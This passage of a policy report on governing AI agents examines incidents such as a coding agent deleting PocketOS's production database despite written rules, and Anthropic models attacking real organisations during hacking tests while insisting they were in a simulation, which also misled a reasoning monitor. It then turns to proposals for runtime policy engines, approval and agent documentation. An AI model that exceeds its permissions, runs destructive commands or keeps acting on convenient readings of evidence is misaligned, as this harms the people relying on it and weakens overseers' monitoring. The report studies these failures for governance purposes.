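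When Crane published his account, the data seemed to be gone. The volume's own backups had disappeared with it, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. But Railway recovered the database from emergency backups it kept at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on April 30 that both sides said the data were back.

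The deletion was reversible, but for more than 30 hours nobody could tell Crane whether it was. This is a problem for any rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions, because whether an action can be undone may depend on another company's backups. The recovery also came too late for the rental companies, which had customers arriving that Saturday to collect cars and no record of who they were.

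Crane put much weight on what he called the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. The explanation is plausible, but the model generated it afterwards in reply to an angry question, so the command that both companies published is much better evidence of what happened.

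### Security tests that reached real companies

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In such a test, the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

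The models produced commands, as they do in any such test, and the software around them ran those commands on any system the network could reach. A properly isolated network would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic says. The models also lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products, which developers normally leave out when measuring what a model can do. The instructions didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to target.

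Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed the first three incidents. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. By September it had changed its view, concluding that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in whichever way let them continue.

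In the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, the models responded differently to signs that their surroundings were real. One model stopped its attack once it realised that they were, though in most reruns it carried on. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that it shouldn't have drawn such firm conclusions about what its models believed from what they wrote.

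Anthropic could do this work because it had kept full transcripts of the tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of tests that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the talk of a simulation misled the monitor as well. In Anthropic's tests, its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. These findings are Anthropic's assessment of its own models, but it has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts and to its staff.

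### The five cases side by side

| Case | What the model or program put out | What turned it into action | What could have stopped it | Which record explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Wrong predictions, then a correct one 1.2 seconds before impact | Driving software that held back the brakes | Volvo's emergency braking; an attentive operator | Driving data, cabin video, tablet data |
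| Cruise, 2023 | A wrong conclusion that the collision was to the side | A rule to pull over after a side collision | A rule to stay put after touching a person; a correct map | The taxi's video and logs; staff messages and interviews for the disclosure |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Orders without a working count | A direct connection to the exchanges | A second check of the installation; an automatic limit | History of the code, emails, trading records |
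| PocketOS, 2026 | A command to delete a volume | Cursor, and a token with too much authority | A narrower token; a delay before deletion | The command, and both companies' accounts of the token |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Commands to attack a target | Test software with an open internet connection | An isolated network; live monitoring | Full transcripts |

In most of these cases, no component had broken down in the ordinary sense. Uber's software reported no faults during the trip, and Exponent found no vehicle fault that contributed to the taxi's crash. Railway's system received a valid token and did what the command specified. The exchanges received properly formed orders from a broker entitled to send them. A check for malfunctions alone would have found little, so the safeguards in the table mostly limit what the system could do.

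### Why the cases don't give a rate

These five cases are not a random sample. The NTSB investigated the Tempe crash because somebody died, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. A coding agent that deletes something less important, at a company whose founder doesn't write about it, may leave no public trace. The NTSB did open an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi hit a student who reported minor injuries, but self-driving cars are investigated much more readily than software is.

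Even a known number of accidents means little without the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one event, that record is statistically consistent with anything from one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. For the dragging, the useful figure would be how often Cruise's cars responded wrongly to collisions, rather than a rate per mile, because the taxi could make that mistake only after a collision.

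In Anthropic's tests, the rate of harmful behaviour varied widely with the situations tested. The first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search if each run was one transcript. When Anthropic recreated the kind of situation in which the incidents had happened, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The first figure includes many tests in which the model had no reason to leave the exercise. Anthropic built the simulation to provoke the behaviour and is unsure how well the results predict what would happen in real use.

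Public incident databases collect cases more systematically, but they depend on what people report. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, describes significant data loss, as Crane did at first, and doesn't mention the recovery. Anyone who added up such entries would count a permanent loss that didn't happen. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the same incident under the hosting company's system as well as the agent, which helps show which connections let agents do damage.

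A count of agent incidents also depends on the definition of an agent. If an agent must contain a language model that chooses the steps, two of the five cases qualify. If an agent is anything automated that acts on a model's output, the two cars also qualify, and under ISO/IEC's definition Knight's program probably does too. The count also depends on how incidents are grouped. Anthropic's tests could be one entry for the shared configuration error, four for the incidents or seven for the runs. Companies that sell security products for agents publish their own tallies, and it helps to check how they made these choices before using the totals.

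Case reports also leave out the harm that automation prevents. Knight's program normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but investigators don't write reports about the days when it worked. This omission also makes it harder to judge particular safeguards. Uber made its cars pause before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Other vehicles ran into the back of its test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and without the pause there might have been more of these collisions. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop.

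## Should rules attach to the model, the agent or the action?

In some of these failures, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, a limit on what the system could do would have prevented the harm whatever the model produced. Such cases suggest that agents are the most consequential component of an AI system to govern. Written out as an argument, the claim is:

1. Harm requires an effect in the world.
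2. The agent produces the effect.
3. The same model is harmless or dangerous depending on the agent's action space.
4. So the agent is where control matters most.

This works well for some harms. But people also act on what models tell them, and a rule on one model can reach thousands of agents at once.

### Harm without an agent

It is hard to deny that a model's output must have some effect to cause harm, since scores that sit unread in a database hurt nobody. But the effect may be a change in what somebody believes, which a model can cause without an agent. A chat assistant without tools can persuade a pensioner to put money into a fraudulent investment or tell a poisoner what to buy, and the person then acts on what it said.

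*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a text conversation moved people's agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash bonuses. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The donors made those payments themselves. Giving to a charity isn't harmful, but a fraudster could use the same skill.

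A tool call takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, whereas a reader may ignore a chatbot. This is a good reason to have stricter rules for agents, but not to have rules only for agents, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week.

### Same tools, different models

The four arrangements on Mill Street support the premise about action spaces because they all used the same leak model. Giving a language model tools can also change how it responds to a request.

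*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open-weight models with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request was presented as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure to comply. The tools could place trades, retrieve patient records or change a student's grade. Fixed rules then checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as skipping a required authorisation.

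The five models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When they had tools and no added pressure, they made an unsafe tool call on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. A developer that tested its model only in chat would therefore overestimate how safe it is. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since the prompts with tools specified which tools to use. All five models are also older and smaller than today's best models.

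The same results also show how much the model matters. Every model had the same tools and the same minimal harness, yet the rate was 10% for Command R 7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's rate was low partly because it seldom used tools. It called one on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Explicit safety reminders helped some models more than others, lowering the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

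Gupta and colleagues also looked for a fix inside the models. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Strengthening it nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at settings that also suppressed harmless tool use or spoiled the model's output. A harness that blocked every call the fixed rules flagged would have interrupted between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs. It would also have stopped all the unsafe calls, but only because those rules define what counts as unsafe, so it would still miss any harm the rules don't cover.

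### A few models behind thousands of agents

The three premises don't show that control matters most at the agent. Even if the agent is the last component before the harm, a rule on an earlier component could prevent more harm for the same effort.

Almost all of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues warn that this may create single points of failure, but also note that it lets evaluators concentrate on a handful of models. That helps regulators, who have limited staff. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025. An office of that size can examine a few model families but not every company's agent.

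Agents built on one model also tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (June 2026) had agents forecast the answers to 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of two agents on the same model. N agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten same-model agents are equivalent to about 1.4 (10 ÷ 7.1). Agents on different models had a correlation of 0.396, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2, so mixing models helps but still leaves the group far short of ten independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that models err together, especially larger models and those from the same company.

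Flaws can spread further through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that each small model may silently inherit the large one's exploitable defects. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that errors can compound in financial markets, because agents that make the same mistake change the prices that all of them read next.

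In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether uniformity is bad in itself. They examine decisions such as hiring and lending, and point out that a single system that combines many algorithms can do at least as well as using them separately. They also doubt that uniformity makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. Even if they are right, a flaw in a shared model can still be fixed in one place.

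The effect of fixing a model depends on which agents can do serious damage. Suppose 1,000 companies each run one agent on the same model, each agent does 100 tasks a day, and a flaw makes the model delete the wrong record once in 10,000 tasks. That comes to ten wrong deletions a day. If the developer halves the error rate, it prevents five a day across all the companies, while a company that removes the delete tool from its own agent prevents one every 100 days.

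Suppose that only 20 of these companies keep irreplaceable records without a backup. Together they suffer one serious deletion every five days. The developer's fix would halve that rate, but a rule that made the 20 companies delay every deletion by 48 hours could prevent nearly all of the serious ones, including those caused by undiscovered flaws. A rule on the model is better for small harms spread over many agents, while a rule on the agent is better when a few agents can do most of the damage.

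### Abilities that tests of the model miss

Rules on models also depend on developers finding out what a model can do before they release it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is getting harder, because users can add abilities that the model didn't have when its developer tested it. They call these additions non-model gains, and describe several sources:

- Extra computation while the model works. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it produced many attempts and combined them.
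- Tools and surrounding software. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
- Restricted assets, such as classified data or military hardware, which the developer may never have had.
- A physical body. An invented fact in a chat is a wrong sentence, but the same error in a robot can be a collision.

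Repeated attempts can make a system much more capable than a test of its model suggests. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail a test that allows one attempt. With 100 independent attempts and a tool that recognises a correct answer, its chance of success is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the gain would be smaller. The developer also can't predict how many attempts a customer will pay for.

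Goemans and colleagues argue that rules on models should be "complemented rather than replaced" by other levels of governance. These include system governance, which covers products that are much more capable than the model they are built on, and entity governance, which covers how a company makes decisions about risk. Cloud providers could watch for unusual computation, though privacy law and cost are obstacles. The paper uses "agent governance" in a narrow sense, to cover delegation and contact between agents through measures such as access limits, agent IDs and communication protocols.

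*Position* considers the objection that the most impressive systems still run on the best models, so the model remains the best place to intervene. It replies that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach dangerous abilities with cheap additions, even if the best models stay ahead. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much each kind of gain contributes. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a model developer would benefit from spreading duties to the companies that build on models. Gardhouse and colleagues, who work at universities and policy organisations, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. An agent's risk depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions, so a classification made before sale can be out of date as soon as a customer adds a tool.

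### Two permitted steps, one forbidden sequence

The simplest rule on an agent is a list of permitted tools, which can be enforced in a way that training can't. For this reason, *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that controlling what a model says and controlling what a system does are separate problems. But a list of tools doesn't account for the order in which the agent uses them.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose judging each step in the light of the steps before it. Before the agent acts, separate software called a policy engine calculates, for each of the company's policies,

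π(A, P, s*, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1,

which is meant to be the probability that the next step would break that policy. The four inputs are:

- A, the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, owner and risk class
- P, the path, meaning every step so far with its input and output
- s*, the proposed next step and its input, but not its result, which doesn't exist yet
- Σ, the shared state, which holds facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read which data

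Suppose the Mill Street utility has a customer service agent that may read customers' files and send emails. The utility rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 10 and gives customer files an 8. One of its policies assigns a score to the agent's next step. If that step would send data outside the company, the score is the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read so far, divided by 10. Otherwise, the score is 0.

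| Path so far | Proposed next step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public price list | Send an email outside the company | 0 |
| Read a customer's file | Save a note in the utility's own system | 0 |
| Read a customer's file | Send an email outside the company | 0.8 |

Ordinary access control would allow all three, because it checks only who the agent is and what kind of step it is about to take. An instruction in the agent's prompt would make the forbidden sequence less likely but couldn't stop it. If the utility sends every score above 0.5 to an employee, the email in the last row waits for a decision.

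The shared state matters when agents work together. The customer service agent could pass the file's contents to a second agent that has opened no sensitive files and so would score 0 when it sends the email. The engine can catch this only if it records the handover and applies the file's sensitivity rating to the second agent.

The policy in this example would also hold up a lot of harmless work. A customer service agent routinely looks up a customer's appointment and emails the customer to confirm it. This also scores 0.8, because the score depends on the order of the steps, not on what the email contains. The utility could exempt emails to the address in the file, but somebody has to think of that exception and the many others like it.

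The engine combines its policies into a single score, the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If one policy returns 0.8 and another returns 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. But if 20 policies each return 0.05, it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, so the engine would hold an email that every policy scored low. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done, before letting them stop anything.

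*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* acknowledges other gaps. Nobody has yet checked the scores against real violations, so a score of 0.8 expresses how serious a concern is more than how likely it is. An agent that can write and run its own code may bypass the engine, or put several steps inside one script that the engine treats as a single step. The paper also reports no experiments. Its authors have a commercial interest because they are affiliated with Kyvvu, a Dutch company whose platform is their example of how to build such an engine.

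### Evidence at the point of action

An agent's path can show that it consulted a drug database, but not that the drug is safe for the patient. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) borrows a solution from human institutions. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence and other evidence from independent sources, but the pharmacist doesn't examine how the doctor reached the decision.

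Under this proposal, an agent can plan however it likes but has no power of its own to carry out designated high-risk actions. To prescribe a controlled drug, it would go through four steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central service, the hub, gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent contacts the patient record system, a drug-interaction service and the licensing authority. Each checks one fact and returns an answer with a digital signature, which covers the answer, the identifier and an expiry time. The agent doesn't have the signing keys, so it can't forge an answer.
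3. The agent takes the answers to the hub, which verifies the signatures and checks that the identifiers match, that nothing has expired and that nothing is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. In the example, the patient must be at least 18, the interaction check must be clear and the licence must cover the drug. If everything passes, the hub issues the prescription or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

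The identifier stops the agent from reusing one patient's interaction check for another. The expiry time limits how old the evidence can be, although a licensing authority could still revoke a licence a minute after confirming it.

Signed evidence can also be wrong. Suppose the utility had required a signed statement that no work was under way on Mill Street before its agent could close valve 17. The maintenance system would still have signed one on the night the contractor failed to file the job. The hub can verify where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this, and adds that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of individually legitimate actions.

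The hub must also be the only way to carry out the action. A hub wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database if Railway still accepted the token the agent found.

Salfeld-Nebgen of metaphora.ai published a working demonstration in May 2026 and gave examples of deploying software and prescribing drugs. These show that the parts work together, but they don't show how the system performs in a hospital, how long the checks take or how often they would block a prescription that a patient needs. Collecting three signed answers is reasonable for a controlled drug but would be excessive for a meeting reminder.

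### Rules about the interface

Some rules could apply to what the user sees and can control. There are precedents outside AI, such as laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agentic systems and identified six features that a regulator could require:

| Feature | What it gives the user | Main difficulty |
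|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | A way to spot a mistake early | The reasoning shown may not match how the model reached its decision |
| Interruption and takeover | A way to stop the agent or do the step by hand | The agent may be halfway through an action |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, such as banks | People stop paying attention |
| Custom rules | Control over when the agent must ask | Vague or malicious rules |
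| Editable memory | A way to correct what the agent has stored | Developers may bury the setting in a menu |
| Sandbox status | Confirmation that the agent is still inside its isolated environment | Nobody has settled on a good measure |

Requiring an interface feature can force changes to the system behind it. A stop button, for example, works only if the harness can halt the agent. Feng and colleagues suggest first requiring what developers have little reason to provide voluntarily. Many developers already display an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few report the condition of the sandbox.

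At least some of this is needed. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. They found none for four others that act on their own. Two browser agents gave users no way to intervene once a task had started.

Interface rules can also address harms that involve no agent. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, its persuasive advantage over coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. The limited AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater. A regulator might consider such a limit for political campaigning, but hardly for chatbots in general, because waiting a minute and a half for every answer would annoy users.

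An interface protects only the people who are looking at it. Many business agents start when an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody watching, and the people below the utility's storage tank have no interface to look at.

### When approval is a real check

Developers commonly address these worries by having a person approve important actions. Someone who knows the situation can notice things that no rule anticipated, such as a contractor flushing a hydrant. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required supervision on sensitive sites and declined some high-risk tasks.

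The obvious weakness of having people review actions is volume. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. At 30 seconds per action, the first takes two and a half minutes a day to review and the second more than four hours. A company whose 100 agents each request approval 50 times a day would need almost 42 hours of review a day, or more than five full-time employees. The paper argues that the system with more requests can be less safe, because a tired reviewer approves dangerous actions along with the rest. Its results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers, but they fit the high approval rates among Claude Code's users.

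Reducing the number of requests isn't enough, however. In a third group in the experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a language model let eight of the agent's 18 actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants still approved these seven 46% of the time, slightly more than the 40% among people who decided on every action.

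Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but few travellers would mind. About a third of the people in both groups let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to defend. The whole day was simulated, so the agent deleted no real files.

An approval request may also give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files and links 105 of them to failures of user review. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the file contains.

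A reviewer can be busy approving actions without checking them. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described approving actions and sending further prompts while thinking only about whether the final result worked. They were less attentive when they were in a hurry or the stakes seemed low. That is a sensible way to divide their effort if they judge the stakes correctly.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends limiting reviewers' workloads, removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and ensuring that reviewers don't benefit from what they approve. It also suggests planting known errors among the requests. If a company plants 20 and a reviewer catches 12, the company knows that its safeguard stops roughly 60% of such errors. This is much more useful than knowing only that the system has an approval step.

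Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as one step a policy can require, not as a system of control in itself, which seems right. Approval works as a check when requests are rare, the reviewer can see what the action would do and can check it independently, and waiting does no harm. An operator who can phone the contractor before closing a valve meets those conditions. If a tank will overflow in 20 minutes, waiting may be the most dangerous choice, so the utility needs a float switch whether or not anyone is on duty.

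### Which level for which harm

The claim that agents matter most is therefore too broad, but a narrower version holds up. When harm comes through a tool call, limits on the agent's permissions are usually the best protection, because they work even against flaws in the model that nobody has found. Other harms call for rules elsewhere:

| Kind of harm | Where a rule does most | What that rule leaves open |
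|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions or manipulation in a chat | The model, sometimes helped by the interface | People can alter models whose weights are public |
| One flaw repeated across thousands of agents | The model | Tools can add abilities that the developer never tested |
| Private data leaving through a series of permitted steps | The agent's path | Code that hides several steps in one |
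| An irreversible payment, deletion or prescription | The action, with independent evidence | False evidence, or another route to the same action |
| Injury or flooding | The equipment, through a separate safety function | Hazards that no engineer anticipated |
| A user who can't see or stop what the agent is doing | The interface | Agents that run with nobody watching |

These levels can work together. If a hospital uses an agent to prescribe drugs, the model's developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, the hospital can restrict the agent's tools, and a hub can require a drug interaction check before each prescription. With so many layers, each organisation may assume that another has done the important work. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and it is worst for the companies that make the tools, which often fall outside AI rules altogether.

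Rules on actions have the advantage of not needing a definition of an agent, since published definitions differ on whether the two-line valve program is one. For example, a rule that nobody may close a valve serving a dialysis clinic without first checking with the clinic applies equally to the two-line program, the language-model agent and the operator on the night shift. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions need such a rule, and this is difficult because a general-purpose agent can take far more kinds of action than a valve program can.

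## What should be documented before an agent is deployed?

Before the water utility's leak-response agent starts work, somebody has to decide which valves it may close and when. If that decision exists only in a tool's settings or in one engineer's memory, the night-shift operator can't look it up. An agent card records it in a written description of the agent's purpose, owner, tools, permissions, autonomy and tests, so that a reader can see what the agent may do, what it may act on, and who authorized it.

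### From datasheets to system cards

AI developers already have many ways to document their work. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen formats, including these four:

| Document | What it describes | What it could cover on Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset's origin, contents and collection | The pressure and flow readings used to train the leak model |
| Model card | A trained model's intended use, test results and known limits | How often a score of 0.92 is a false alarm |
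| System card | A whole system's risks, safeguards and test results | How well the supplier's agent software resists misuse |
| Reward report | What a system that learns from feedback is rewarded for, and how it changes | Nothing, unless the agent learns from operators' corrections |

The utility could have all four and still have no record that the agent can close valve 17. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) explains that model, data and system cards describe how developers built and tested a system, but don't set binding rules for a particular deployment. The developers usually couldn't set such rules. The company that trained the language model, for example, doesn't know about Mill Street. A system card comes closest, because a product may have built-in approval steps, but only the utility can authorize that product to control its valve.

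Mavračić's policy card is a file of such rules that software can read. Each rule specifies who is acting, the action, its object, a condition and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or refer it to someone else. For example, a rule could deny the leak agent permission to close valve 17 while the schedule shows work on Mill Street. An exception needs a named approver, a reason and a time limit, such as 12 hours.

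Software can check a policy card for missing entries or an expiry date earlier than its start date, but it can't determine whether closing a valve at three in the morning is wise. The rules also need enforcement. PocketOS's coding agent was given written instructions not to run destructive commands, and it deleted the database anyway. Mavračić's format can be connected to software that blocks prohibited actions, and it is much more useful that way than as extra text for the model.

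### What the public can find out

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields about each of 30 prominent agents. They used only public information and ran no tests of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries. By publication, 23% of them had responded, and only four developers had sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%). Agents for businesses had the highest share of empty safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

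Developers also publish more about what their agents can do than about how safely they do it. Nine of the 30 agents have published scores on capability benchmarks, while 25 have no published results from internal safety tests. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents that operate at the highest levels of autonomy have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

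Staufer and colleagues count four agent-specific system cards in their findings, but the true number may be lower. In a case study, they credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that Claude Code can run. Such a section is useful, but it covers less than a document about the whole agent would.

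A developer may have run a test even if the Index has an empty field for it. The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information, and "None" only when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. A developer may test its agent privately, show the results to customers under a confidentiality agreement, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin. Some developers may also have published more since December 31, 2025, the Index's cutoff date. But outsiders can't check what isn't public, so a small business choosing between two agents can't tell one that nobody tested from one whose developer kept good results secret.

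A completed field may not help much, since the average entry is 14 words long. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but doesn't publish the method or the results.

The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems as of the end of 2024. About 70% had public documentation and half had public code, but only 13 had a public safety policy. Published internal safety evaluations were available for five systems, and external ones for six.

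Five agents had published internal safety results in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the total number of agents fell from 67 to 30, so the share rose from 7% to 17%. This is weak evidence that developers became more open, because the 2024 list included 18 academic projects, while the 2025 list selected prominent products. In both years, most of the published safety testing came from a few large companies. The researchers also changed most of the fields between editions.

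### What companies want on an agent card

The Agent Indexes are mainly for outsiders. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) asked people inside companies what they need to know about their own agents. They interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts, and surveyed 370 executives. Some companies now have thousands of agents, many of them made by employees who don't write code.

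The interviewees wanted something like the nutrition label on food. It would identify the agent's owner and developer, assess its risks, and describe its inputs, outputs, abilities and expected behaviour. Elsayed and Jones also include three entries that a traditional model card lacks:

- Interacting entities are the tools and other agents that the agent works with.
- The autonomy level is, for example, task-level, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous.
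- Evidence of least privilege shows that the agent can reach only the data and tools its task requires.

"Semi-autonomous" could describe almost any agent. The user roles that Feng and colleagues propose, such as approver and observer, would be more informative because they specify what a person still has to do.

Least privilege is easy to claim but often missing in practice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that has to summarise the open issues in one code repository. The agent needs only two read-only tools for that repository. If the user signs in with a common type of broad access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

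Evidence of what an agent can access should come from the system that grants the access. If Crane had described PocketOS's token on a card from memory, he would have left out that it could delete data. A trial on a test database would have revealed this.

A card should also list who may give the agent instructions, because narrow permissions don't solve every access problem. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, described an employee with access to patients' health information who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no such access. The colleague can then get that information through the agent, even if the agent can reach only the records it needs.

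The demand for cards comes from the ten interviews. The survey results that Elsayed and Jones report concern other measures. For example, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails that way. Both authors work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they recommend that such software generate the cards. Their card is a preliminary prototype, and they don't test whether it prevents mistakes. Still, the entries they propose address real failures, including the one at PocketOS.

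### Inventories and configuration records

Someone has to know that an agent exists before they can write a card for it. Nearly all the interviewees wanted to start with an inventory of a company's agents that records who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is still active. Writing cards for 3,000 agents at two hours each would take one person more than three years. A sensible compromise would be to give every agent one line in the inventory and write full cards only for those that can change important records, spend money or control equipment.

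An inventory can also show how agents are connected. Suppose the utility's customer service agent has no valve tool but can pass customers' reports to the leak agent. A false report of a burst main might then lead the leak agent to close valve 17. Neither agent's list of tools would show this connection. Elsayed and Jones recommend a dependency graph, a map of which agents and tools can affect which others, directly or through several steps.

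A configuration record lists the exact version of every part of an agent. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) applies methods that software engineers have long used to control changes. It treats each prompt, tool, model and agent as a separate item with its own version. Editing an item creates a new version and leaves the old one intact. A baseline is a fixed set of versions, so the utility could use one to record which combination it tested and approved.

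A change to one item can make the agent's card wrong:

- The utility changes the prompt from "protect the network" to "minimise water loss". The agent has the same tools, but may now close the valve on weaker evidence.
- The supplier updates the valve tool so that it accepts a list of valves. It is still called "close valve", but one call can now shut off a whole district.
- The supplier switches to a new language model. The test results on the card describe the old one, and Gupta and colleagues found large differences in unsafe tool use between models that had identical tools.

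For the same reason, the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which a third party would issue, would need renewing after such changes.

Quessadda-Vial also describes how to work out what a change affects. Suppose each item is marked "unaffected", "review" or "retest", and takes the most serious mark among the items it depends on. If a new language model gets "retest", the mark spreads to the leak agent and from there to its card. It may also reach the crew's scheduling agent, which reads the leak agent's messages and writes to the schedule that the leak agent checks. The marks stop spreading despite this loop, because a mark can only become more serious. Each item's mark can rise at most twice, so six items allow no more than 12 changes. Quessadda-Vial proves that the general method always stops and has a single result.

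The method can follow only recorded dependencies. If nobody records that the leak agent reads the schedule, a change to the scheduling software won't trigger a review. Quessadda-Vial tested the model on configurations from three agent frameworks and found that it kept the information needed to govern them, but this doesn't show whether companies will keep their records complete.

### The other "Agent Card"

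The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets one agent delegate work to another. It has its own "Agent Card", a machine-readable manifest that advertises an agent to other software. An agent with a task to delegate can download the card from a standard web address and decide whether to use the agent it describes.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) count 14 fields in version 1.0. Eight are required: the agent's name, description, version, connection details, capabilities, input formats, output formats and skills. The field for the organisation that provides the agent is optional.

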